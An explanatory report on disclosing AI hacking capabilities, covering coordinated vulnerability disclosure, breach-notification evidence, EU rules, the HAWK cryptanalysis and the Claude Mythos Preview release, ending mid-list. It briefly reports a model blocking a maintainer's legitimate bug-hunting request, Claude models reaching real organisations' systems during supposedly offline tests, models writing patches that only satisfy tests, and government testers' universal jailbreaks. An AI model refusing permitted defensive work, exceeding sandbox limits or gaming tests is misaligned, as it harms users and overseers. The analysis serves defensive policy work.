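# Transparency as a mitigation for dangerous AI capabilities in cybersecurity

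## What can be disclosed about a hacking-capable AI model, and to whom

In AI governance, transparency means telling people outside an AI company what its models can do, how they performed in tests and what has gone wrong with them. Researchers and policymakers have proposed it mainly for frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time. California, New York and the European Union each require some form of it. Transparency is awkward in cybersecurity because news of a software weakness helps attackers as well as the people who must repair it. Government tests have confirmed that some frontier models can now find such weaknesses and break in through them with little human help.

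### Flaws, exploits and patches

Suppose a lock maker has sold a million households the same front-door lock, which opens if someone pushes in a strip of plastic at the right angle. This defect is a vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone make a product do what its owner did not allow. The strip, together with the knowledge of the angle, is an exploit. The maker's remedy, a small metal plate, is a patch, and it protects only the households that install it. While the maker doesn't know about the defect, or has no plate to offer yet, the defect is a zero-day, because the maker has had no days to fix it.

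An attacker can copy a software exploit with no extra work and run it against every machine reachable over the internet, whereas a burglar who can pick a lock still has to walk to each door.

Definitions of a zero-day vary. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines a *zero day attack* as any attack on a "previously unknown" vulnerability. Google Threat Intelligence Group counts only flaws that attackers used before a patch was public. A flaw that an AI model finds in a laboratory and nobody has used would fall outside Google's count, but it is a zero-day in the wider sense of a flaw that the maker does not know about or has not fixed.

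According to the engineering association IEEE, a vulnerability causes harm only when someone capable of exploiting it has a way to reach it. Releasing a patch doesn't protect organisations until they install it. New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) worked with foreign partners on the flaws that attackers used most in 2023, and found that attackers were still successfully exploiting some of them up to two years after disclosure because organisations had not installed the updates.

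### What an AI agent adds

Security testers have long used programs such as Nessus, which scans for known flaws, and Metasploit, which delivers exploits. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) describes such tools as passive instruments that follow fixed signatures and scripts, while a human expert decides what to try next. An AI agent, a language model that uses tools to pursue a goal over many steps, can make that decision itself. When one approach fails, it can use the error message to choose another, and it costs less than an expert.

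The lower cost makes more targets worth attacking. Attackers used to pass over niche and custom-built systems because each took so much manual effort. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that AI agents need not be expert hackers to make attacking these systems profitable.

Agents also work quickly. In August 2026, Madhavapeddy repaired a flaw in a web library for the OCaml programming language, as described in *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (2026). An agent built a working exploit for a test server in under a minute, and probes for the same kind of flaw reached Madhavapeddy's website about ten minutes after the proposed fix became public.

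*Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that more than 100,000 vulnerabilities had been publicly disclosed in 2026 by 13 November, more than double the total for 2025. Criminals also have AI hacking capabilities. In May 2026 Google reported, in *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*, the first attacker it had seen with a zero-day exploit that it believed AI had helped to develop. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, and Google thinks its discovery of the exploit may have prevented that.

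Finding a flaw is the same task whether the goal is to exploit it or fix it, so a model that does it well can help both attackers and defenders. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) therefore leaves open which side AI will favour. In *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, Google's deSouza (2026) expects that, after a dangerous transition period, code will be harder to exploit than ever because developers will have built such models into their work.

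That period is dangerous because, once a flaw is discovered, an attacker needs only one working exploit, while a defender needs a patch that closes every route to the flaw without breaking anything else, and then has to install it on every affected machine. AI has so far helped less with the defender's work. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had two frontier models from mid-2026 write patches for six serious vulnerabilities. The models seldom produced a complete fix. They often closed only some of the vulnerable paths, or added checks that satisfied the tests but left the root cause in place. People are struggling too. Hendrix and Faler note that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch flaws, and that a run of outages in November, at Microsoft and the US aviation regulator among others, suggested that hurried patches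 were breaking things. Defenders are short of time and staff, and early information can at least give them more time.

### Three kinds of disclosure

A developer can disclose a capability: this model finds zero-days in web browsers, say, or turns a known flaw into a working exploit. The usual place for such a statement is the system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests, risks and safeguards. (Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop a model from helping with attacks.)

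Evaluation results are the evidence for a claim about a model's hacking ability. They include scores on sets of hacking puzzles and performance on a cyber range, a simulated computer network in which testers see whether a model can carry out a whole attack. Outsiders can use the results to judge the claim if the method is disclosed too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that a score alone can mislead. It is too high if the model saw the test questions in training, and too low if the testers did not draw out everything the model could do. Outside groups have reportedly used better supporting software to get more hacking ability out of some models than pre-release tests had measured.

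Incidents are events in which something went wrong. For cybersecurity, *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists cases in which a model produced malware that criminals then used or took part in illegal access to a network, as well as any theft of the model itself. It also proposes including near misses. An incident report can contain indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as addresses or file signatures, that let other defenders recognise the same attack. California, New York and Illinois law uses the term "critical safety incident" for the AI incidents that a developer must report to the state.

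### Three audiences

Publication reaches everyone who might need to act, but it also reaches attackers. It lets independent researchers dispute a company's claims about its own product more fully than any private report does.

A developer can instead share the information with a government in confidence. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are the specialised bodies for this, and they also test models themselves. Kolt and colleagues wrote in 2024 that a government recipient must keep the information secure, understand it, have the staff and legal authority to respond, and be independent enough to do so impartially. They added that governments would have to build up this combination.

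The third audience is other companies, including rival AI developers, whose models may have the same ability or weakness, and the software makers and security firms that do the repairs. A safety report can give away trade secrets to rivals, so Kolt and colleagues would send details of how a model was trained to governments only, and share risks, incidents and safeguards with developers that contribute their own reports. Independent experts would see the same safety information, but the general public would not receive any of these reports.

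Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, propose that companies publish a summary of information about the models they use in-house and give the more sensitive detail to regulators and trusted outside auditors through secure channels. That only works if somebody is obliged to send the detail. In its safety framework, the published rules on which capabilities call for which protections, one developer states an "aim to share relevant information" with authorities if a model reaches a critical capability and poses an unmitigated risk to the public. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that the company decides what any such report contains and makes no commitment to publish its evaluation reports.

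### How information could reduce harm

The most direct benefit of disclosure is that defenders can prepare. Security researchers already practice coordinated disclosure, in which the finder of a flaw tells the software's maker privately and publishes after a fix or a deadline. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) proposes extending this procedure from single flaws to whole capabilities. Whoever discovers a dangerous capability in a model would report it to a central coordinator, ideally inside the US government, which would pass the report to the agencies and companies able to respond. In the proposal's hypothetical example, a developer notices partway through training that its model has become much better at breaking into critical infrastructure. The US cybersecurity agency receives the warning before release, and the government and the developer then use the model to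 find and repair the weak points first.

This depends on a head start over malicious actors. Under the proposal, a head start exists if they either do not yet know that the capability exists or know but cannot get a model that has it. Once a developer announces the capability publicly, the head start depends on malicious actors being unable to get such a model.

Officials can also use information to set conditions, such as ordering tests of comparable models or requiring a developer to guard its model better against theft. They find it hard to act without specifics. The same proposal quotes US congressman Ted Lieu on what he would need in order to legislate: "I would need to know what is the threat or the harm".

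Disclosure can also affect the developer, because a company that expects outsiders to read its test results has a reason to test properly and keep its promises. The evidence for this is thin, though. Charnock and colleagues cite research showing that employees tend to do better work when they anticipate an audit, but their situation is quite different from that of a technology company in a commercial race. Their examples of outside testing are firmer. Anthropic and OpenAI gave AISI and CAISI access to unpublished versions of the filters that screen users' requests. The government testers found ways around them, including universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat a safeguard across many kinds of request, and the companies used the findings to strengthen the filters. These improvements depended on giving skilled testers access to the filters, and a published summary would be unlikely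 to have led to them.

Finally, companies can learn from each other's failures, as airlines do from accident reports. *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an example from July 2026. A competitor's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review the transcripts of its own tests, and it found that three Claude models had got into the real systems of three organisations. The tests should have had no internet connection. The earliest intrusion dated from April, and the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed nothing.

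### Two costs

Attackers also read disclosures, and how much they gain depends on the detail. A statement that a model can break into a certain kind of system tells them that such a break-in is possible and perhaps where to look. A full account of a developer's safeguards can show them how to evade those safeguards, a risk that Charnock and colleagues acknowledge. Technical details of a flaw give them most of what they need to exploit it. Even a patch can now help them write an exploit. *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) reports that Google came across an AI system designed for this purpose. Telling fewer people, or telling them in sequence, reduces the risk but also reduces the number of defenders who are informed.

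The other drawback is that a developer may stop looking for dangerous capabilities if reporting them hurts it. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2006) models this problem for ordinary products. In the model, a firm can investigate how risky its product is. If disclosure is voluntary, investigating is fairly safe, since the firm can advertise good findings and withhold bad ones. If disclosure is mandatory, bad findings reduce its sales, so it investigates less. Mandatory disclosure therefore makes firms reveal more of what they know, but they know less, and society can end up worse off. This result holds when firms have no liability for harm or are liable only for negligence. Under strict liability, where a firm pays for harm regardless of fault, mandatory and voluntary disclosure lead to the same outcome.

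This applies only loosely to AI. A consumer who hears of a risk can decline to buy, but the victim of a cyberattack has usually had no dealings with the developer whose model the attacker used. A law could also require developers to test their models, though they could still do so half-heartedly. Still, Kolt and colleagues have the same worry about AI safety tests. They suggest legal protection for companies that report in good faith, and sharing reports with other companies without naming the developer.

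The worry has become more concrete since Polinsky and Shavell wrote. Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that in October 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission was demanding documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents, and Brinsa argues that system cards and incident logs are starting to look like legal evidence. Neither account shows that a developer has tested less as a result, but a company's lawyers could still conclude that it should, as Polinsky and Shavell's model predicts.

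### Telling and acting

*Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George et al., 2025) sorts 831 measures from 13 published frameworks into four groups. It places transparency measures, such as risk disclosure and incident reporting, in a different group from technical safeguards and from operational steps such as limiting who may use a model or releasing it in stages. The separation reflects a difference in how the measures work. A system card can help stop an attack only if someone reads it and acts on it, whereas a filter can block a request for an exploit without anyone outside the company knowing about the filter, and a patch protects a machine whether or not the owner knows why.

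Direct measures also have gaps. When Madhavapeddy asked Anthropic's Claude Fable to look for further problems in the faulty OCaml code, the model's safeguards blocked the request, even though Madhavapeddy was responsible for the repair. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, did the work. A company's restrictions apply only to its own models, and they are weakest for open-weight models, because anyone can download and run the parameters and the company can neither withdraw the model nor monitor its use. For such models, warning defenders so they can prepare may be most of what can still be done.

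A developer may announce a capability and restrict access to it at the same time. If no attack follows, it is hard to tell whether the announcement or the restriction was responsible. Judging a disclosure requires knowing who learned what and when, whether they could check it or had to take the developer's word, and what they did because of it.

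## Publishing software flaws before and after AI could find them

Security researchers have argued for decades about whom to tell when they find a flaw, and a few teams have measured some of the consequences. Their results are the best available evidence on whether disclosure reduces harm. Most of this evidence dates from when finding a serious flaw took a skilled person weeks or months, so it applies only partly to AI.

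### Secrecy, full disclosure and deadlines

A person who finds a flaw can keep it secret, or tell only the software's maker and never publish it. Attackers can't exploit a flaw they don't know about, and publishing it would alert them all at once. But someone else may find the same flaw. Secrecy also gives the maker little reason to fix the flaw quickly, since it pays for the patch while its customers suffer most of the damage from an attack.

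Full disclosure means publishing the details of a flaw immediately, whether or not a patch exists. Its supporters argue that companies neglect private reports but respond to public ones, and that users who know about a flaw can at least switch off the affected feature while they wait for a patch. *Before We Knew It* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2012) observes that most people on both sides of this debate expect publication to bring more attacks. Supporters count on the threat of those attacks to make the company act, so the dispute is about whether a faster patch is worth the additional attacks.

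Coordinated disclosure, in which a private report is followed by publication, is a compromise between secrecy and full disclosure. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for zero-days in widely used software, gives makers 90 days to release a patch. If the maker meets the deadline, the team normally waits another 30 days before publishing the technical details, so that users can install the patch. If the maker misses it, the team publishes anyway. The maker gets time to work before most attackers hear of the flaw, and the deadline adds some of the pressure that supporters of full disclosure want. When attackers are already using a flaw, the team allows only seven days, because secrecy then mainly keeps the information from defenders.

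In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial in which, about a week after reporting a flaw, it announces the affected product, its maker and the date the deadline expires, without describing the flaw. Companies that build the affected code into their own products can then plan for a patch.

### Whether publicity speeds up patches

A deadline is useful only if makers work faster when they face publicity. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) tested this with records from CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates flaw reports, and SecurityFocus, a website where researchers posted flaws publicly. It compared how long makers took to patch flaws that were already public with how long they took when the report was still private. Using a statistical model, it estimated that publication made a maker that hadn't yet patched a flaw nearly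 two and a half times as likely to do so at any given moment. If that likelihood stayed constant over time, an average wait of 100 days would shrink to about 40.

Makers also responded faster to severe flaws, and open-source makers were faster than those that kept their code closed.

The comparison probably understates the difference between publicity and true secrecy, because CERT/CC normally published after 45 days and makers who received its private reports knew that publicity was coming. On the other hand, the comparison wasn't randomized, and researchers may have rushed to publish flaws that makers would have patched quickly anyway. The Shape of Code (2016), a blog that re-plotted figures the team had made available, dates the data to 2001–2003, before most software updated itself. A study of release dates also can't detect whether a quick patch was a poor one.

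### Attacks before and after publication

Faster patches do little good if publishing a flaw helps attackers more than it helps defenders. To find out what attackers do, researchers have to observe attacks on a flaw before it is announced, when nobody is looking for them.

Bilge and Dumitras got around this by searching old download logs. They worked at the security company Symantec, whose products had recorded both harmless and malicious program files downloaded to 11 million Windows computers, with the owners' consent. Once a flaw became public and Symantec could recognise the malware that exploited it, they searched the logs for those malicious files. If one had appeared on someone's computer before the flaw was published, they had found a zero-day attack.

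They identified 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before publication between 2008 and 2011. For 11 of these, nobody had previously known about the early attacks. The attacks went on for an average of 312 days before publication, and the longest lasted 30 months. Attacks on 15 of the 18 flaws hit fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers. After publication, the number of attacks rose by a factor of between 2 and 100,000, depending on the flaw.

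The upper end of that range needs caution because the researchers counted downloads of malicious files before publication but detections by antivirus software afterwards. Publication also led Symantec to write the signatures that made detection possible. Still, the number of distinct malicious files exploiting the flaws also grew enormously, and Bilge and Dumitras think the most likely explanation is that criminals copied proven exploits into other malware.

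The study covers only flaws that attackers had found first, so it can't show what happens when a well-meaning researcher publishes a flaw that no attacker knew about. But the researchers also looked at other exploited flaws from the same period and found that attacks on 42% of them began within 30 days of publication.

The rise in attacks supports the case for secrecy, but the 312 days weaken it. During that time, attackers could use the flaws while the software's makers and the antivirus companies didn't know about them. One worm, Conficker, infected about 370,000 of the computers over more than two months before anyone published the flaw it used. The number of attacks also doesn't measure how much damage they do. A few undetected intrusions into a defence contractor may do more damage than thousands of attempted infections that antivirus software blocks.

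Publication also makes an exploit less valuable. Bilge and Dumitras mention that some buyers of exploits pay in instalments and stop paying when a patch appears. Attackers can respond by using an exploit while it still works. The people who broke into the security company RSA in 2011 sent the same malicious file to 15 organisations in the two weeks before the flaw it exploited became public.

### Telling the victims of a data breach

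Data breach laws are the closest precedent for the incident reports that some states now require from AI developers. These breach laws require a company that loses customers' personal information to tell those customers, who can then warn their bank or freeze their credit report so that a thief can't open accounts in their name. Legislators also hoped that the expense and embarrassment of notifying customers would persuade companies to protect their data better.

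California's data breach disclosure law came first, and by the end of 2009, 45 US states had one. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, used the laws' different start dates as a natural experiment. Using identity theft complaints made by consumers to the US Federal Trade Commission in each half-year from 2002 to 2009, they tested whether complaints in a state fell after its law took effect, relative to states without a law at the time. This comparison removes the effects of permanent differences between states and of any change that affected the whole country at once. They also adjusted for income, unemployment, population and other kinds of fraud.

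The laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1% on average.

Counting breaches would have been more direct but misleading, because companies have to report more of them once a law is in force, so breaches appear to rise even if security improves. Judging an AI reporting law by the number of incidents reported will run into the same problem. Romanosky and colleagues acknowledge that complaints are also an imperfect measure, since many victims never complain and the data don't separate thefts that began with a breach from those that began with a stolen wallet. They argue that mixing the two makes their estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. They also checked whether states with more identity theft had passed laws sooner, which could have distorted the result, and found no such pattern.

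However, an earlier analysis by the same team, with data up to 2007, found a reduction of only about 2%, as the blog Schneier on Security reported in *State Data Breach Notification Laws*. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) calls the question of whether these laws work "far from settled". One difficulty is that the laws differ. Kesari, in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, points out that some require companies to notify regulators as well as consumers, and that they vary in who can enforce them and in how likely harm must be before a company has to send a notice.

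A reduction of a few percent is plausible, since breach notices reach people after the theft and leave them to protect themselves. The legal scholar Fred Cate, whom Romanosky and colleagues quote, thought that notices do too little and shift the burden onto customers if breaches cause real harm, and are a needless expense if they don't.

### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers to compare the three policies. Suppose attackers use a flaw once a day while few people know about it, and ten times a day once it is public. Suppose also that users who install the patch late suffer another 100 attacks under every policy. The total is then the daily rate multiplied by the number of days until the patch, plus 100.

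If the finder keeps the flaw secret, the maker is in no hurry and releases a patch on day 200, after 200 attacks, and the total reaches 300. If the finder publishes immediately, the maker releases a patch on day 30, but there are ten attacks a day until then, which makes 300 before the patch and 400 in all. With coordinated disclosure, the patch arrives on day 60 and the flaw stays little known until then, so there are 60 attacks before the patch and 160 in all.

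Now suppose AI lets more attackers find the flaw themselves, so an unpublished flaw attracts five attacks a day. Immediate publication still leads to 400 attacks, because everyone already knew about the flaw, but the other two policies lead to more than before.

| Policy (all figures invented) | Patch released | Total attacks, 1 a day before publication | Total attacks, 5 a day before publication |
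|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Day 200 | 300 | 1,100 |
| Immediate publication | Day 30 | 400 | 400 |
| Coordinated disclosure | Day 60 | 160 | 400 |

On these numbers, secrecy becomes worse than immediate publication once an unpublished flaw attracts more than 1.5 attacks a day, while coordinated disclosure remains better than immediate publication up to five a day. A shorter deadline would restore that advantage at five a day, because if the maker could produce the patch by day 30, while the flaw was still unpublished, the total would be 250 attacks. In this example, shorter deadlines are therefore better when AI makes flaws easier to find, provided that makers can meet them.

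When the maker can't finish a patch in time, a deadline can lead to more attacks. Suppose there is again one attack a day before publication, the finder publishes on day 90, and the maker needs until day 120. There would be 90 attacks before publication, 300 between publication and the patch, and 100 from late installation. The total of 490 is higher than under secrecy or immediate publication. Researchers who enforce deadlines accept this risk in individual cases because makers would stop taking deadlines seriously if researchers always extended them.

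### How AI changes the assumptions

The increase from one attack a day to five represents the chance of rediscovery, when someone else finds the same flaw independently. Before AI, this chance seemed low. *Study examines 200 real-world 'zero-day' software vulnerabilities* (2017) describes research by the RAND Corporation, a US policy institute, which had rare access to a private collection of more than 200 zero-days. RAND estimated that outsiders would discover and disclose only about 5.7% of such a collection within a year. Exploits stayed useful for an average of 6.9 years after the flaw's private discovery. These odds suited an intelligence agency that wanted to use a flaw, or a company that didn't want to pay for a patch.

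They are unlikely to have lasted. *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence*, a 2026 RUSI commentary by Tuncdogan, argues that the ability to find flaws with AI is likely to spread, and that companies in both the US and China have already built systems that do it. Two people who give similar models the same code may well find the same flaw. Nobody has yet repeated RAND's measurement for flaws that AI can find, so the figure of five in the example is a guess, though the direction of the change is probably right.

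The example also holds several things fixed that AI is likely to change. It assumes ten attacks a day after publication, but an attacker with an AI agent can turn a published description into an exploit sooner, which would make immediate publication worse too. It also assumes the maker has only one flaw to repair, but Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview has found so many flaws that maintainers have struggled to keep up. A maker with hundreds of reports can't patch every flaw in 60 days just because each has a deadline.

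The example also leaves out what users can do without a patch. Early publication helps them more than the totals suggest if they can disconnect the affected machine or block one kind of traffic, and less if the flaw is in a hospital device that nobody can switch off.

### The time from publication to exploit

The least realistic assumption is that installing a patch late always allows 100 attacks. A patch shows attackers which lines of code the maker changed, and those lines usually reveal the flaw. The damage depends on whether attackers can build an exploit before users install the patch.

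The time attackers take to exploit a published flaw had already shrunk before capable AI agents were common. Google's Mandiant, which investigates break-ins, estimated that attackers took an average of 63 days to exploit a newly patched flaw in 2018 and 2019, but five days in 2023. VulnCheck, which tracks exploited flaws, recorded 884 flaws first known to be exploited in 2025. Attackers had exploited about 29% of these on or before the day the flaw appeared in the public catalogue, up from about 24% in 2024.

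These figures cover only the small minority of published flaws that anyone exploits, and they don't separate attackers who used AI from those who didn't. Publication can't have caused an attack that started before it. In those cases, some attackers already knew about the flaw when defenders learned of it from the public entry, and delaying publication would not have protected anyone from those attackers.

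The evidence on AI's contribution in 2026 is mostly official warnings and individual cases. New Zealand's NCSC warned in June, in *Frontier AI* (2026), that AI shortens the time between the discovery and exploitation of newly published flaws, but gave no figure. It also told organisations to assume that attackers will get in. Probes reached Madhavapeddy's website ten minutes after a proposed fix became public, which shows how short the interval can be, but a single case does not establish the average.

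If intervals of hours become normal, withholding technical details after a patch will lose much of its value in coordinated disclosure. Project Zero withholds them for 30 days so that users have time to install the patch. The delay helps when it takes skill and effort to work out the flaw from the patch. If an AI system can do that in minutes, withholding the details matters much less, and users are exposed for roughly as long as they take to update. Open-source projects are even more exposed, because they often discuss and test a fix in public before releasing it. They can prepare the fix privately instead, but then fewer people can check it.

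### Reporting exploited flaws in the European Union

Coordinated disclosure is mostly voluntary, but the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 regulation on software and connected devices, makes one part of it compulsory. From 11 September 2026, a manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours to a national computer security response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The manufacturer must also tell affected users about the flaw and, where necessary, what they can do about it. Manufacturers that break these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The reporting duty also covers products already on sale. Most of the regulation's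 other requirements start in December 2027.

Manufacturers must report a flaw only once they know that attackers are using it. If an AI model finds a flaw during laboratory testing and the model's developer tells the manufacturer, the manufacturer may report it but doesn't have to. Restricting the duty to flaws already under attack limits the extra risk, since at least one attacker already knows about the flaw by the time officials must be told.

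The first report may still arrive weeks before a patch, which leaves some risk. In 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the law, dozens of security experts signed an open letter against the 24-hour deadline. They feared that government agencies would accumulate descriptions of unpatched flaws, which spies could steal or the agencies could use for surveillance. The final text lets the national team that receives a report delay passing it to other countries on security grounds. In exceptional cases, it also lets the manufacturer keep most of the detail from wider circulation at first. These provisions address some of the objection, but they also mean that fewer defenders are informed.

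### HAWK: a flaw in something nobody used yet

Publishing a flaw does the least harm when nobody depends on the flawed product. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a mathematical method that lets a computer check that a message or website is authentic. An international team designed it to withstand future quantum computers, which could break most signature schemes in use today, and entered it in NIST's public competition for new standards. It had survived two years of expert review, and no product relied on it.

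Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview found a much faster attack on HAWK. The model worked for about 60 hours, which cost roughly $100,000. The researcher working with it was not a specialist in this kind of cryptography and mostly helped it keep its work organised.

HAWK hides its secret key in a lattice, a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions. An attacker can recover the key by finding two points in such a grid that are as close together as possible, and the work grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The model found a symmetry in HAWK's lattice that nobody had managed to exploit. *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* (Straznickas and Weis, 2026) uses this symmetry to prove that an attacker can recover a key of size n by solving the problem in only n/2 + 1 dimensions, or 257 for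 a key of size 512. The estimated work of breaking the smallest version fell from 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to break, but HAWK would have needed keys twice as long to regain its intended security, and short keys were much of its appeal.

Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June 2026. It published the full method on 28 July, with code that demonstrates the attack, and the announcement went to NIST's public mailing list at the same time. According to *AI CRYPTANALYSIS / POST-QUANTUM STANDARDS* (Qtonic Quantum Research Team, 2026), a cryptographer confirmed the result within about five hours, and the designers withdrew HAWK about 17 hours after the announcement. That speed is a little misleading because the designers had known about the attack for weeks. This was coordinated disclosure, and the remedy was unusually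 easy because the designers could withdraw the scheme without users having to install anything.

Keeping the attack on HAWK secret would have gained little. Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, says in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) that three or four earlier attacks had come very close. A human researcher reached similar results later the same week. If NIST had made HAWK a standard before anyone published the attack, fixing the flaw would have involved replacing HAWK in every product that used it.

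Anthropic published again on 30 November 2026, this time about the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two quantum-resistant standards that organisations are already adopting. As The Hacker News reported in *Claude AI Finds Quantum Attack on ML-KEM and ML-DSA Math* (2026), unreleased Claude models had found a quantum algorithm that solves some of the underlying problems faster than any earlier method as keys grow very large. At the key sizes in use, it would need far more computation than the best known attacks, which are already impractical. Anthropic had sent drafts to outside cryptologists and the US government, and it released computer-checked proofs with the papers. A group of 21 independent cryptographers published an assessment at the same time, which explained how little the result changed and advised organisations to keep moving to the new standards.

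Days later, Anthropic and OpenAI withheld what they had found. On 2 December the US National Security Agency told the operators of national security systems to speed up their move to quantum-resistant cryptography, because AI companies had privately reported discoveries affecting some systems in use. The Hacker News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Confirm Internet Cryptography Weaknesses Found During AI Model Testing* (2026) reports that the two companies identified themselves on 5 December. Their researchers had separately found weaknesses in cryptography the internet relies on. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public, and they kept their methods secret.

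Defenders could act on this warning without the details, because the replacement standards already existed. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, moved its target for finishing the switch from 2029 to 2027. Google set a date in March 2027 for its Chrome browser to start rejecting one widely used kind of key from the authorities that vouch for websites, although its announcement didn't mention the discoveries. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, published its own plans but noted that nobody had shared the discovery with it. It had to decide how fast to move without being able to judge how serious the weakness was. Attackers also lacked the method, but they had learned that looking for one with a strong enough model was worth the effort.

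## Claude Mythos Preview: announcing a capability while withholding the model

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the model that later broke HAWK, and restricted access to it. The company said the model could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and web browser, and was too dangerous to release to the public. About 50 organisations received access so that they could repair important software before other developers built equally capable models. People have since argued about whether outsiders could trust the disclosure and how much it achieved apart from the restricted access.

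### How the news came out

The model's existence leaked before the launch because Anthropic had left a store of content for its website unsecured, according to techyes' *Anthropic claude mythos breach humiliation*. By 2 April, US congressman Josh Gottheimer had written to the company about his fear that hackers would use the "upcoming" model, as Axios reported in *Gottheimer presses Anthropic on source code leaks* (2026). Anyone who followed AI news, including attackers, could therefore have heard of the model before Anthropic explained its plans for it.

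A smaller group knew about the model before the public did. In February, more than five weeks before the announcement, Anthropic started using an early version to look for flaws in open-source software (Anthropic, 2026). According to the launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026), many partners had already been using the model for several weeks, and the company had been discussing the model's hacking abilities with US officials.

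Anthropic called the limited-access programme Project Glasswing. The announcement named 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access to the model. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. It promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned, and published a first update on 22 May.

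Anthropic also published a system card. *Section 3*, an outside summary of the card's pages on cybersecurity, reports that the model scored close to the maximum on nearly all existing hacking tests. The safeguards were user vetting and automated monitoring for prohibited use.

Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported on launch day that OpenAI was finishing a comparable model and would also restrict access, offering it only to a small set of companies through a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber.

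### What Anthropic published

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest account, and it comes from Anthropic's own testers. They put a program and its source code on an isolated system with no internet connection and gave the model a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a vulnerability. They ran many copies at once and told each to concentrate on a different file, starting with the files the model had rated most likely to contain flaws. Each copy read the code, ran the program to test its guesses, and reported any flaw it found. Another copy then filtered out reports of trivial flaws.

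In one test, Mythos Preview had to build exploits for flaws in Firefox that Mozilla had already patched. It produced working exploits 181 times, while Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. According to a footnote, the target was a test program imitating part of Firefox. It lacked the sandbox that normally confines an attacker, so these exploits alone would not be enough to take over someone's computer.

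Another test covered about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand open-source projects. The testers graded the worst crash each model could cause from 1 to 5, where 5 meant full control over what the program did next. Opus 4.6 reached level 3 once and never went higher, while Mythos Preview reached level 5 on ten fully patched targets. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports a smaller difference on CyberGym, a standard set of hacking tasks, with scores of 83.1% for Mythos Preview and 66.6% for Opus 4.6. The CyberGym scores alone would have understated how much better the new model was at building exploits.

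Carlini and colleagues also described a few flaws in detail. The oldest was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. When two computers exchange data over the internet, they number the bytes, and the receiver reports which ones have arrived. OpenBSD kept a list of the gaps. It checked that the end of a reported range was plausible but didn't check the start. An attacker could send a starting number so far out of range that the arithmetic overflowed, and the number would pass as both below the gap and above everything received so far. OpenBSD would then delete the only entry in its list and crash when it tried to attach a new entry to the deleted one. The thousand runs that turned up this flaw and several dozen other findings cost less than $20,000 in total.

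A 17-year-old flaw in another operating system, FreeBSD, was more dangerous because it let anyone on the internet take complete control of certain servers. Mythos Preview found it and wrote the exploit with no human help after the first request. An outside company had shown that Opus 4.6 could exploit the same flaw, but only with human guidance.

The testers then gave the model a list of 100 known flaws in Linux. It picked 40 that looked exploitable and built working exploits for more than half of them. The team published two of the exploits in full, reasoning that patches had been available for over a year. The more difficult one took less than a day and cost under $2,000, whereas such work had usually taken a skilled researcher days or weeks. Even without access to the model, organisations that install patches late could learn from this how little time they have.

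Anthropic withheld most of what it had found. More than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, and Carlini and colleagues described those only in general terms, without naming the products. They published no details of the browser exploits, which were among the most serious.

### Committing to a secret report

Carlini and colleagues recognised that this made their claims hard to check, and they used cryptography to offer partial proof. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single letter gives a completely different one. With a sound function such as SHA-3, which Anthropic used, nobody knows a practical way to reconstruct the file from the string or to make a second file with the same string. A company can use this to commit itself to a report that it can't publish yet:

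1. It writes the report on the flaw and computes the hash.
2. It publishes the hash and keeps the report secret.
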